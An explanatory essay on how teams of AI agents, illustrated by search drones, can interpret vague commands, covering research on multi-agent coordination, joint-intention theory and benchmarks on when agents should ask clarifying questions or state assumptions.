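All this raises the question of whether a team, rather than a single agent, should interpret the command. When Kim and colleagues gave both the same total budget for reasoning, single agents did about as well on average as teams that communicated. Single agents succeeded in 46.6 percent of tasks, compared with 47.7 percent for teams of equals, 46.3 percent for teams with an orchestrator and 45.2 percent for hybrids.

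The average combines very different results from different tasks. In financial analysis, an orchestrator and its subagents raised success from 34.9 to 63.1 percent, because one agent could read a company's filings while another followed the news. In a crafting task based on the game Minecraft, a lone agent succeeded 56.8 percent of the time, while the different kinds of team ranged from 17.0 to 34.6 percent. When the task was to make a wall, a lone agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the wall in three turns. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which all the agents could already see.

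Anthropic's results look much more favourable to teams. Its lead agent with subagents scored 90.2 percent higher than a single agent on the company's internal research test. Anthropic also reports that its agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many, so the team probably used close to four times as many tokens as the single agent. On a separate web-browsing benchmark, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. Much of the team's advantage therefore probably comes from doing more work, though some may come from having several agents.

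The most robust pattern in Kim and colleagues' data is that extra agents stopped helping once a lone agent could solve more than about 45 percent of the tasks. Kim and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The stronger models of late 2026 will pass that mark on more of the same tasks, although people will also give them harder ones. All six benchmarks ran on computers, and some comparisons used only 20 tasks per configuration.

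Even a very capable drone can't photograph both ends of a valley at once, so searching the valley takes several drones. Interpreting the command may not take several agents. If one agent plans as well as several in discussion, as in the equal-budget result, the operator gains little by having six drones debate what "search" means, and could have one agent decide and all six carry out the search. Searching separate strips resembles the financial task, where the parts hardly depend on one another, while sharing a small landing site is more like the crafting task, since each drone has to wait for the one before it to land.

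### Letting one agent make the changes

Cognition's remedy in 2025 was to have one agent do the work in sequence. Yan argued, according to jxnl.co, that actions carry implicit decisions. An agent that draws a pipe has also chosen a style, a scale and a rule for collisions, usually without saying so. A second agent can follow those choices if it starts after the first has finished and can see everything it did, but not if the two work at the same time.

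Working in sequence is slow, and the history eventually grows longer than a model can handle at once. Cognition trained a separate model to compress this history while keeping the important decisions, which Yan admits is a lot of work. Extra agents can still help by reading. Yan points out that the designers of the coding tools Claude Code and OpenCode limited subagents to tasks such as listing files and looking up information. Even these subagents can bring back contradictory information, which the main agent then has to resolve without having seen what they saw.

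By April 2026, Cognition had changed its position somewhat. It announced that it had built a few specific multi-agent arrangements into Devin, and it summarised the principle as "agents contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded" (Cognition, 2026). This means several agents may investigate and advise, but only one makes changes.

ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) describes a setup in which Devin writes code and a second agent reviews it. By design, the reviewer starts without Devin's history and has to work out from the code what is going on. It finds an average of two bugs in each batch of changes, 58 percent of them severe. Devin then uses its knowledge of the user's instructions to discard suggestions that are out of scope. For larger jobs, a manager agent divides the work among child agents and combines their results. Cognition calls unstructured networks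 of negotiating agents "mostly a distraction".

The bug count shows that the reviewer finds real problems, but without a comparison it can't show that withholding the history is the reason. The reviewer may also miss the same problems as the coder. According to ZenML, Cognition accepts that any bias the two share comes from training, and assumes that the training is good. That assumption may be fair for spotting a crash, but it is much weaker for a vague command, where the likely error is a misreading that both share. A reviewer of the drones' plan would also need the operator's original words, because a plan for the wrong search can be free of internal mistakes.

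Cognition's rule applies quite well to the valley if "writes" means changes to the plan. Six drones can photograph the ground at the same time without undoing one another's work. But one agent should make the decisions that affect all of them, such as defining "searched" as two low passes, moving strip 8 from one drone to another, or ending the search. This arrangement works best when choices are closely connected and mistakes are hard to undo. Its main weakness in the valley is that it depends on the radio. If the agent that keeps the plan loses contact behind a ridge, the other drones can't change the plan, even when the need is obvious. They need a rule for that case, such as carrying on with the last plan and passing control to a named deputy after five minutes.

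### Writing a full task for each subagent

Anthropic kept its subagents working in parallel and had the lead agent describe their tasks in enough detail. It found that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on which tools and sources to use, and clear boundaries for its task. For the semiconductor question, one subagent might research the 2021 car industry crisis, another the supply chains of 2025, and a third the policies that governments adopted in between.

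The orchestrator in the valley could write to drone 3: "Find a missing walker. Search strips 5 and 6 only, strip 5 first, with two thermal passes each. Mark a strip as searched only after both passes. Drone 2 has the stream, including the part that crosses strip 5. If you see a person, hover, send the position, and wait for instructions. Land by 17:40." The sentence about the stream matters most for compatibility, because drone 3 could not have inferred that boundary from its own task. Without that sentence, both drones might search the same bank, or each might leave it to the other.

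Anthropic also had to tell the lead agent how much effort a task deserves. Early versions created as many as 50 subagents for simple questions. The revised instructions prescribe one agent making three to ten tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research. Operators who give short commands rarely specify how thorough to be, and without a rule like this, each subagent would decide that differently.

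This method suits work that divides into nearly independent parts. Anthropic currently advises against multi-agent systems where all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, as in most coding. A detailed description also passes on the orchestrator's mistakes more effectively. If the orchestrator wrongly chooses likeliest-first, six precise tasks will remove the vagueness that might have led one drone to notice the error. Anthropic also found that small changes to the lead agent could change the subagents' behaviour unpredictably, so descriptions that work today may need retesting after an update.

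The 90.2 percent improvement is for the whole system and doesn't isolate the effect of better descriptions. The evidence for better descriptions is Anthropic's account of what went wrong without them. That account is credible because the company was describing faults in its own product, but it doesn't include the rate of duplicated searches before and after the change.

### Shared context and a record of decisions

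An orchestrator can also give every subagent the full history: the operator's words, the files or maps it has consulted, its questions and the answers it received. Yan recommends this because a summary leaves out details that seem unimportant to the agent writing it. If the operator mentioned in passing that the walker is afraid of dogs, an orchestrator might leave this out of drone 3's task, although it would explain why she had left the path near a farm.

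Full context helps agents start with compatible readings of a command, but it doesn't keep those readings compatible. Yan acknowledges that parallel agents still make conflicting choices because they can't see what the others are deciding. Suppose all six drones have the operator's complete briefing, but it doesn't define "searched". If drone 2 counts an area as searched after one pass and drone 5 after two, the map will be wrong.

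The missing piece is a record of decisions made after the briefing. An entry could give the open question, the choice, who made it and which drones it affects:

- "Searched" means two thermal passes. Decided by the orchestrator at 15:02; applies to all drones.
- The bank of the stream inside strip 5 belongs to drone 2. Decided by the orchestrator at 15:04; applies to drones 2 and 3.
- Stay at least 300 metres from the school. Inferred from the operator's remark about the exam; applies to all drones.

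A drone would check the record before settling an open question, and add its decision if it found no entry. As a rule, it would record a choice only if knowing about it would change what a teammate does or how the operator reads the map. For example, drone 4 would record that it skipped a steep bank, but not the angle at which it held its camera over one.

Two drones may try to settle the same question at once, for instance when both reach a wood that lies across their boundary. The record then needs a rule for which entry counts. The simplest rule is that one agent approves all entries. This agent is like Cognition's single writer but has a smaller role, because it approves only the drones' shared definitions and boundaries while they still search in parallel.

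Communication takes up agents' attention. Anthropic's early subagents distracted one another with too many updates, and long histories can make models worse at using the information they contain. ZenML reports that this is one reason Cognition starts its reviewer with a fresh context, and that Cognition has not yet solved how to pass on context without overwhelming the recipient. Kim and colleagues found that performance levelled off at about 0.39 messages per turn of reasoning. They studied teams working on text and software, and the threshold for a drone team will probably differ, but a short record of decisions seems a better use of a weak radio link than a running commentary from six drones.

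### Committing to a goal together

A record of the team's decisions doesn't oblige a drone to tell the others when a decision stops making sense. Researchers worked on this problem long before language models. In *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997), Tambe repeats an example from the AI researchers Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque. Drivers in a convoy are a team because they share a goal and have obligations to one another, unlike drivers in ordinary traffic, who coordinate by obeying signs.

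Cohen and Levesque's theory of joint intentions says what those obligations are. A team has a joint persistent goal to achieve some result p when three conditions hold:

1. All members mutually believe that p is not yet true.
2. They mutually know that they all want p to become true.
3. They mutually believe that each of them will keep p as a "weak goal" until they all know that p is achieved, impossible or irrelevant.

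A team member has p as a weak goal if it is still pursuing p, or if it has privately discovered that p is achieved, impossible or irrelevant and has committed itself to making the whole team aware of this. The goal becomes irrelevant if q, the reason for having it, turns out to be false. A member may therefore stop working towards p on its own evidence, but it must commit itself to informing the team.

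Team members mutually believe something when each of them believes it, believes that the others believe it, believes that the others believe that everyone does, and so on. No finite exchange over a radio that can lose messages fully achieves this, because the sender of the last message can't be sure it arrived. Practical systems approximate it with a request, a round of confirmations, and repeated messages when an answer is missing.

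Joint intentions also allow the problem that worries the operator most. If six drones jointly commit to "the valley is searched by dark", three can cover the valley evenly while three search the likeliest places first, and all six will have kept their commitment. Tambe makes this point by citing Nicholas Jennings's observation that team members with the same goal might follow different paths that cancel each other out.

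Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus's theory of SharedPlans closes this gap by also requiring agreement on the method. Members of a group with a full SharedPlan mutually believe in the same "recipe", a set of actions that together accomplish the task. For each action, some member or subgroup has a plan to carry it out. The others must believe that this subgroup has a workable recipe, but they needn't know what it is. For instance, drone 5 has to know that drone 2 will search the stream, but not which bank drone 2 will fly along first.

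Teams usually have only a partial SharedPlan, in which some steps are undecided, some tasks have no owner or some members haven't yet heard what the others believe. This is roughly the state of a team that has just received a coarse command. Under the theory, members have a reason to fill the gaps because each intends that the whole group succeed. If nobody has taken strip 11, a member with that intention will volunteer or suggest someone else.

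### STEAM in the valley

Tambe turned these ideas into a working program called STEAM, a set of about 300 general rules for teamwork. He used it for simulated football and for two kinds of simulated helicopter mission, one with up to eight pilot agents and the other with up to sixteen. His group had first programmed coordination separately for each situation, which worked with two or three helicopters. With more helicopters and more complicated missions, the teams failed in ways nobody had anticipated.

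In one exercise, a company of helicopters sent a scout ahead. The scout crashed into a hillside, and the others waited indefinitely for its report. In another, one pilot processed its orders before the rest and flew off alone. Another pilot removed a threat on the route but didn't tell its teammates, who planned an unnecessary detour around it. Once, every helicopter ran out of ammunition, and the company still didn't conclude that the mission was over. The programmers could have added a rule for each case, but they would have discovered each new case only after it caused a failure.

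In STEAM, some steps of a plan belong to one agent and others to the whole team or a subteam. A shared step begins only after the agents who share it have jointly committed to it. The following example shows how this would work for the drones, using the longer order in which the operator explains that a walker is missing.

Drone 1 receives the order and sends the others a request. The goal p is that by dark they have found the walker, or have a map showing which strips they searched and which they didn't. The reason q is that she is still missing. Drones 2, 3, 4 and 6 confirm. Drone 5 doesn't answer, so drone 1 repeats the request until it does. Nobody leaves early, as the eager helicopter pilot did. If drone 5 refuses because its camera is broken, no joint commitment exists. Tambe left negotiation after a refusal to later work, but the obvious response here is to make a new request to the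 remaining drones. (Whether one of them should question the request instead is a matter for the section on who should ask.)

The team next agrees on the method, which is to search the stream and the hut before the remaining strips. Drones 1 and 2 form a subteam for the stream and commit to searching it together. The other four track only whether the pair still intends to search it and still can. Each drone decides alone how to fly its own strip. Each also keeps its own copy of the shared facts, such as the strip list and the landing site, but may change that copy only as part of a step the team has jointly taken on, so Drone 4 can't decide by itself that one pass is enough.

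Halfway through, drone 4's battery drains faster than expected, and it can no longer cover strip 8. It has to tell the team before it returns home. The team then commits to replanning, and drone 3, which has finished early, offers to take the strip. Drone 4 might instead crash without sending anything. The helicopters that waited for the dead scout had no rule for this case, but here the teammates should infer from the missing position reports that strip 8 needs another drone.

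The search can end in three ways, and in each case the drone that finds out must tell the others. If drone 6 sees the walker, it reports that the goal is achieved. Because the next step is to guide rescuers to her, STEAM's rules would have it send her position as well. If fog fills the valley, the first drone to find it can't see the ground reports that the goal has become impossible. If the operator tells drone 2 that the walker has turned up at home, q is false, and drone 2 reports that the search is irrelevant. Without that last report, the other five drones could go on looking for her. Smaller changes to the operator's wishes are harder to handle, and the section on drift covers them.

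Writing down the stopping conditions also shows how the two main readings differ. In a search for one missing walker, finding her ends the work. If the water company needs the whole valley empty before it opens the dam, the drones still have to search every other strip after they find her. Drones that had to agree on p and q would probably discover this disagreement before take-off, while drones that agreed only on "search the valley" might not discover it until one of them finds somebody.

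STEAM helps most when agents have separate views of a changing situation and no central agent can follow everything. It requires more communication than giving six drones their tasks, because everyone involved in a joint step must agree to it, and one missing reply can delay the whole team. Tambe's agents send fewer messages by weighing the effort and risk of sending each one against the harm that silence might do. The overhead would be higher for teams of language-model agents that communicate in full sentences. Kim and colleagues' fitted curve implies about 69 turns of reasoning for a team of six, compared with 7 for a lone agent, although the teams they studied were mostly smaller than six.

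Language-model agents can also agree to the same command while interpreting it differently. Tambe's helicopters didn't have this problem because they selected each step from plans that programmers had written, so its name referred to the same rules in every helicopter. Six language-model drones can all confirm "search the valley before dark" while three mean one search and three mean another. To expose such differences, the request has to specify which strips to search, in what order, with how many passes, and what ends the search. A drone that had intended to start at the top of strip 10 could then refuse a request to start at the stream.

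## When should agents ask instead of assuming?

Drones can agree on which strips to search, and in what order, and still plan a search the operator didn't want. Only the operator can confirm whether the plan is right. When a command leaves a detail open, an agent can guess or ask the operator before acting. A wrong guess wastes work, but a question takes up the operator's time and may delay the search.

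### Fifty minutes against five

Let p be the probability that the agent's best reading is right, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the cost of asking. An agent that acts at once has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L. An agent that asks loses c and nothing more, assuming the answer settles the matter. It should therefore ask when

(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose a wrong search wastes 50 minutes before the operator notices, and asking a question takes 5. The drone should ask when 1 − p is more than 5/50, so when its confidence p is below 0.9. In the earlier calculation with two goals, a drone that had heard only "search the valley" gave a probability of 0.85 to the goal of finding people quickly. Acting on that would waste 7.5 minutes on average, so it should ask. Adding "before dark" raised the probability to 0.97 and cut the expected loss to 1.5 minutes, which is less than the time a question takes,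 so the drone should act without asking.

This formula treats all wrong guesses as equally bad and considers only one question. *Value of Information* (2026) gives a more general version. For each possible question, the agent works out how well it could do after each possible answer and averages these results, weighted by how likely each answer is. From this average, it subtracts how well it would do by acting now and a penalty for asking. It then asks the question with the highest score, or acts if no score is positive.

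*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes REVOIR, an assistant that chooses between asking and acting by comparing a few sampled questions and actions. It penalizes long messages from either side, so a question that needs a long answer from the operator has to be more useful to be worth asking.

An answer is useless if the agent would do the same thing regardless, as *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) shows formally. A drone might be unsure whether the missing walker was staying at the hotel or the campsite, but it needn't ask if the search order is the same either way. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) makes the related point that uncertainty in human conversation matters most when mistakes have serious consequences. A drone with no idea which end of its strip the operator would start from has a confidence of 0.5, but a wrong choice would waste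 perhaps a minute.

### What the simple rule omits

The agent has to estimate p itself and may get it wrong. On the day of the dam release, the correct probability that the operator wanted people found quickly was 0.63, but a drone with the wrong prior estimated 0.97. It would expect to lose only 1.5 minutes by acting, when the correct expected loss was 18.5 minutes, so it would act without asking. The rule therefore doesn't protect against confident mistakes. Designers can reduce the problem by checking an agent's confidence against its record. If readings it rates at 0.95 turn out right only 80 percent of the time, it should use 0.8 in the formula and therefore ask.

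Asking does not always help. If the operator has an even chance of knowing the answer, asking removes half the expected loss, so the drone should ask only when its confidence is below 0.8 instead of 0.9. The operator may also misread the question and answer wrongly. *CAPTURE* (2026), a study of agents that remember their users' preferences, models this as a fixed chance of error in the reply. With a 5 percent chance of error, the drone would still lose 2.5 minutes on average after asking, so the threshold would be 0.85. The study assumes that the error rate is fixed and gives no evidence on how accurate real replies are.

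Sometimes the agent can find the answer elsewhere. If a drone needs to know when the exam ends, it could check the school's website. Suppose checking takes one minute and works 60 percent of the time, while asking takes five minutes. Checking first and asking only if that fails takes 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 3 minutes on average. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies this choice when one person supports several tasks at once. Searching leaves the person free to help with the other tasks, though each failed search lowers the chance that the next will succeed.

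According to the same study, an agent can keep working while it waits for a reply. Both readings of the valley command include the ground along the stream, so the drones could start there and ask on the way. The question might then take only a minute of the operator's attention, and would be worth asking whenever confidence is below 0.98.

Irreversible acts raise L. For example, a drone can't undo flying low over an exam. If the operator would consider that as bad as losing 500 minutes, the drone should ask unless it is at least 99 percent sure that the flight is acceptable. Agents might not apply this threshold unprompted, since those in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* reacted only weakly to the possible damage. A fixed rule to ask before certain acts is safer than relying on the agent's own estimate of L.

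If the operator is out of reach, c includes the wait. A drone behind a ridge that won't regain contact for an hour shouldn't wait to ask if a mistake would lose at most 50 minutes, however unsure it is. It should pick the reading that is easiest to reverse, or follow a default the operator set in advance. But it should wait before flying low over the school unless it is about 88 percent sure of its reading, because a 12 percent chance of losing 500 minutes is an expected loss of an hour, the same as the delay. While it waits, it can search somewhere else.

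### Do agents notice what is missing?

Most of the evidence comes from software, where tests can show whether an agent did what the user needed. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) started with 500 reports of real problems in Python programs and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to shorten each report until it described the general problem but lacked the details needed to fix it.

Six language models tried to repair the programs in three settings. In the first, they received the full report. In the other two, they received the short version, and only in the last could they ask questions. A user simulated by GPT-4o, which had the full report, answered them. If the report didn't contain an answer, the simulated user said it didn't have that information.

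All six models did better when they could ask questions, with success rates up to 74 percent higher, but none did as well as with the full report. Claude Sonnet 4, from Anthropic, reached 89 percent of its full-report performance, while Meta's Llama 3.1 70B reached 54 percent. However, the prompt told the models that details were missing and required them to ask, so the results show how much questions help an agent that already knows it needs them.

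A second test measured whether the models noticed the gaps. Each model received either the full or the short report, at random, and was free to ask or not. The researchers tried three prompts that encouraged questions to different degrees. With the strongest encouragement, the results were:

| Model | Short reports on which it failed to ask | Full reports on which it asked anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18% | 3% |
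| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 66% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% |

Only Sonnet 4 did well on both counts, and its results depended on the prompt. When it was merely told to ask if something was unclear, it missed 44 percent of the short reports. Llama asked about nearly everything, and Qwen never asked. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the test counted only questions in the first three turns, so the figures are weak evidence of how often the models of late 2026 ask. But they show that telling a model to ask more can simply increase its needless questions.

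The models also differed in how they asked. In the test that required questions, Qwen asked the user an average of six and Sonnet 4 asked four, but they got nearly the same amount of information. Sonnet 4 read the program first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. Deepseek often asked about details of the code that a user wouldn't know. Qwen sometimes asked which files to change, then searched for them itself even after the user had answered.

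### Well-cited answers to the wrong question

Research agents, which search for sources and write long reports, seem to notice missing information even less often. In the first part of *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), three junior researchers used such an agent for two weeks and reworded their queries until the answers satisfied them. Of the 203 reworded queries, 176 added information missing from the first attempt, usually the scope of the question, a technical term or a preference about the answer.

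Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from queries in three benchmarks and gave them to three agents: DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch, and GPT-5.4 with search tools. Nothing in the instructions warned the agents that a query might be incomplete. The researchers sorted the responses by whether the agent asked the user for clarification, stated an assumption and went ahead, or showed no sign of noticing a gap. On one benchmark, ResearchQA, with all three kinds of detail removed, the shares were:

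| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| DR Tulu | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

The answers covered much less of what the original query asked for. GPT-5.4's average score on ResearchQA fell from 0.61 to 0.22, and Tongyi's from 0.84 to 0.33. But for the two agents that cited their sources, the share of citations that supported the text did not fall significantly, so a user who checked the citations would have found no sign of the problem. One query asked about using inhaled tranexamic acid to stop bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsillectomy, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs.

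Other missing details did no harm. When the researchers replaced "sodium hydroxide" with "a base" in a query about purifying biogas, the agent discussed sodium hydroxide anyway and its score went up. An agent that asked about every missing detail would have asked which base the user meant, even though it didn't need the answer.

The study also found that, in three of the four kinds of incomplete query, answers with stated assumptions lost more quality than answers from agents that didn't notice anything was missing. This doesn't show that stating an assumption is harmful, because agents probably noticed the larger gaps more often, and those were harder to guess. The main reason to state assumptions is so that someone can correct them, and nobody did so in the study.

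### A second agent that looks for gaps

An agent repairing code may be too busy with the next step to consider whether its instructions were complete. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, therefore gave that job to a separate agent, which follows the history of the work and looks for missing information while the main agent reads and edits the code. They tested the pair on a version of the same 500 software problems with information removed. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair solved 69.40 percent of the tasks, while a single agent doing both jobs solved 61.20 percent.

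*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the figure was 54.80 percent when agents asked no questions. Letting a single agent ask questions therefore added 6.4 percentage points, and separating the two jobs added another 8.2.

The Claude pair asked questions on 68.8 percent of tasks, about three each time. It solved 76.9 percent of the tasks where it didn't ask, about the same as an agent that could not ask at all, so it mostly skipped questions where they were unnecessary. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 in the same arrangement asked on 87 percent of tasks, with almost nine questions each time. Both solved 69.40 percent of tasks overall, so an operator would much prefer Claude, which asked fewer questions.

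The arrangement also changed the timing of the questions. The single agent asked 43.9 percent of its questions late in the work, after it had built on its guesses, while the pair asked most of its questions in the early and middle stages. Late questions are less useful because the loss they could have prevented has already happened. For example, a drone that waits until dusk to ask whether the operator wanted even coverage can do little with the answer.

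### What one more question is worth

The long tasks in *LHAW* include office work and jobs that combine several online tools. The benchmark's software removes one or two pieces of information from a complete task, drawn from the goal, the constraints, the inputs (such as which file to use) and the context. Agents then try the shortened task several times. The benchmark classifies the missing information as critical if they always fail, and as less serious if they sometimes succeed or reliably infer what is missing. The final set has 285 shortened tasks.

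Claude Opus 4.5 solved the complete version of each of 100 online-tool tasks at least once in three attempts. On shortened versions of the tasks, it solved 47 percent without asking questions and 78 percent when it could question a simulated user. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 42 to 74 percent, but it asked questions in 97 percent of its attempts, compared with 73 percent for Opus. On a set of software repairs, GPT-5.2 asked often and improved from 69 to 91 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than GPT-5.2 without asking, at 79 percent, but it asked in only 11 percent of attempts when it could and did not improve.

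How much asking helped depended on what information was missing. When the online-tool tasks lacked a constraint, asking raised Opus's success by about 41 points. When they lacked context, Opus solved 92 percent without asking, and asking didn't improve that. There seem to have been only about a dozen tasks of this second kind, however. In the valley, this suggests asking how far to stay from the school before asking for background.

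In another test, the prompt told Sonnet 4.5 how busy the user was. When the prompt described the user as a busy executive, the model asked 124 questions over 300 attempts and scored an average of 16.7 points higher than without questions. With the standard prompt, it asked 186 questions and gained 23.3 points. When the prompt described a supervisor sitting beside it and waiting to help, it asked 266 and gained 25.6. The first 62 extra questions added 6.6 points, and the next 80 added only 2.3. The model also asked more often when the missing information was critical, so a plain description of the user's situation influences its behavior in roughly the right way.

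*LHAW* also found that describing a detail vaguely can be worse than leaving it out. When a task said "the file" or "an appropriate color", agents often made a confident wrong assumption, whereas they were sometimes more likely to notice a detail that was missing altogether. Similarly, "Keep clear of the school" sounds like a complete instruction, so a drone may not notice that it gives no distance.

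Agents that can ask questions may still not ask them well. Scale AI reports that on another benchmark, *HiL Bench*, agents with full information solved 80 to 90 percent of tasks within three attempts. With partial information and a tool for asking a person, the best solved around 30 percent. That shortfall is much larger than in *LHAW*, so how much performance agents recover by asking depends on the tasks.

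### Picking out the questions that matter

An agent can be unsure because the job is hard or because the request is unclear, and it should ask the user only in the second case. A drone that can't tell a rucksack from a rock through fog should fly lower instead of asking, because the operator can't see any better. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, has the model rate the two kinds of uncertainty separately at each step, with one score for its confidence in its next action and another for how much it estimates the request leaves out. If the second score passes a threshold, the program makes the agent ask.

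The method needs only a prompt, so it works with commercial models whose internal workings are hidden. Matsnev tested it with five models on simulated shopping and household tasks, half of which lacked necessary information, and measured performance by F1, which falls when an agent misses gaps or asks needlessly. On the household tasks, the average F1 was 73 percent higher than with a single confidence score. Matsnev warns that models tend to be overconfident, and dividing their confidence into two numbers doesn't correct that. In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues make a similar division for the individual settings an agent must fill in when it uses a tool.

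Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, decide whether a coding agent should ask a question by comparing programs written for each possible answer. The agent lists many possible questions, each with two plausible answers, and discards those that are irrelevant or that the user has already answered. For each remaining question, it writes three programs per answer and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question if the two groups consistently produce different output on at least one input. The agent then asks the user up to five of these questions, one at a time, and drops any that an earlier reply has made unnecessary.

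On a benchmark of 499 programming tasks, 80 of them complete, CONTRA asked more of the necessary questions than the other methods and fewer unnecessary ones. Averaged over four models, 45 percent of its questions matched a gap that the benchmark's designers had marked as important, and it found 38 percent of those gaps. For Edwards and Schuster's method, the figures were 33 and 24 percent. With GPT-5.5 and a plain prompt, 59 percent of questions matched a real gap, but the model found only 15 percent of the gaps. CONTRA still missed most of the important gaps, and more than half of its questions were unnecessary.

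The drones could apply the same test with a flight planner. If they were unsure whether "the school" means the building or the grounds, they would plan the search both ways. If no strip comes near either, the routes are the same and the drones don't need to ask. The test covers only the answers the drones think of, so it wouldn't reveal that the operator is looking for a campfire.

### Training a model to ask

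Training usually rewards a model for completing a task or giving a good answer, so it has little incentive to ask questions. Rewarding it just for asking would also fail, because it could earn the reward with useless questions. Researchers therefore try to measure how much a question helped.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) measure how much a question and its reply raise the probability that the model assigns to the user's true goal. They know the goal during training, so they can compare its probability before the question and after the reply. The model earns a reward for a question that raises this probability, and zero for not asking. The simulated user must not reveal the goal in reply to a generic question such as "Can you tell me more?", because the model would then learn to ask only that.

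One study trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of agents that handle customer service for a shop. In one comparison, it raised success across shop and airline tasks from 15.4 to 17.8 percent, with about one question per task. Rewarding questions that another language model judged good lowered success to 13.2 percent, mostly because of worse results on the airline tasks. The gain is small for a test with 165 tasks, but the comparison gives some reason to reward questions for what they achieve rather than for how good they look.

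A question doesn't help an agent if the answer, however informative, wouldn't change its plan, or if the user doesn't know the answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) reward a model for avoiding both kinds of question. They first studied which missing details were most associated with failure in 700 incomplete software tasks. Details of the error seemed to matter most, although the ranking was uncertain. They also compared questions that could be answered from the full report with ones that couldn't. A user can usually say what address appears in an error message, for example, but not which part of the program's internal logic failed.

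CLARITI, a small model with 8 billion parameters, was rewarded for asking relevant, answerable questions. The coding agent it served solved about 37 percent of its tasks, as many as when GPT-5 asked the questions. CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions per task, and GPT-5 asked 5.1. In the same study, extra questions often stopped helping or made results worse, because the replies filled the agent's context with irrelevant material.

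Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, train a model both to ask good questions and to know when to ask. Their method, CIGAsk, measures the value of a question by deleting the user's reply:

gain = log P(right answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(right answer | same conversation without the reply)

Suppose a user asks for a company's tax losses from a table that covers 2018 and 2019. The model asks which year, and the user replies "2019". If the right answer has a probability of 0.6 with that reply and 0.2 without it, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1. If the reply doesn't change the probability, the gain is zero. The conversation includes the model's question in both cases, so hints in the question's wording don't add to the gain. A fixed copy of the model calculates the probabilities so that the measure doesn't change as the model learns.

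The gain provides no feedback when the model fails to ask, so CIGAsk adds a second reward. This reward is 0.3 when the model asks about an unclear query, -0.3 when it fails to ask about an unclear query or asks about a clear one, and 0 when it answers a clear query directly.

On a benchmark of financial questions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way asked for clarification on about 87 percent of the unclear queries and 26 percent of the clear ones. When a prompt let the untrained model choose whether to ask, it did so on about 33 percent of the unclear queries and 41 percent of the clear ones, which is worse than asking at random. After ordinary training on example conversations, it never asked. CIGAsk scored 0.795 for answer accuracy, compared with 0.581 after the ordinary training.

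Even so, a user might find the model's questions tiresome. Only about 16 percent of the queries in this benchmark are unclear. Among 1,000 queries, the model would ask for clarification on about 140 of the 160 unclear ones and about 218 of the 840 clear ones, so roughly three in five of its questions would be needless. Most commands to a well-briefed team should be clear enough to follow, so the rate of needless questions matters at least as much as the rate of missed gaps.

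Training with these methods requires knowing the right answer, the user's goal or which tasks lacked information. For the valley, someone would have to record what operators meant by their commands, and few organisations keep such records.

### Stating an assumption and carrying on

Questions interrupt the operator, may leave the agent idle, and can make the operator trust the agent less if they are too frequent. An agent can avoid much of this by telling the operator what it has assumed and starting work. The operator then needs to reply only if an assumption is wrong.

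The same calculation shows when this is better. Suppose a message stating the drone's assumption takes the operator a minute to read. If the assumption is wrong, there is an 80 percent chance that the operator corrects it after 10 minutes of wasted search, and otherwise the full 50 minutes are lost. A wrong assumption then costs 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 18 minutes on average, plus the minute for reading. The expected losses in minutes are:

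| Confidence in the best reading | Guess silently | State the assumption and carry on | Ask and wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 18.5 | 7.7 | 5 |
| 0.85 | 7.5 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 0.97 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5 |

With these invented figures, the drone should ask when its confidence is below about 0.78, state its assumption when it is between about 0.78 and 0.97, and continue searching without comment above that. Under the simple rule, the drone would have stopped to ask at 0.85, because the rule compared asking only with guessing silently.

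The result depends heavily on whether the operator reads the message. If the chance of a correction is only 20 percent, the drone loses 7.3 minutes by stating its assumption at a confidence of 0.85, and asking is better again. An operator who says nothing may agree, or may have missed the message while on the phone to the walker's family. The drone shouldn't become more confident because nobody has objected, unless the operator has at least acknowledged the message.

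Another condition for carrying on is that a correction can still help. Once a drone has disturbed the exam, the operator's objection comes too late. The drone should ask first about acts it cannot undo, limits the operator has set, and any choice that most of the later work will depend on. For a search order, a camera setting or the format of a report, stating its assumption is usually enough.

An agent with good background knowledge has more reason to proceed without asking. In one of the *Ambig-SWE* tasks, a program misread years written with two digits, and the short bug report didn't say what the rule should be. Qwen recalled the published standards for dates, assumed that the user wanted to follow them, and wrote a correct fix, so asking would have gained nothing. The drones can make similar assumptions where rescue teams have an established practice, provided that this operator's team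 follows it.

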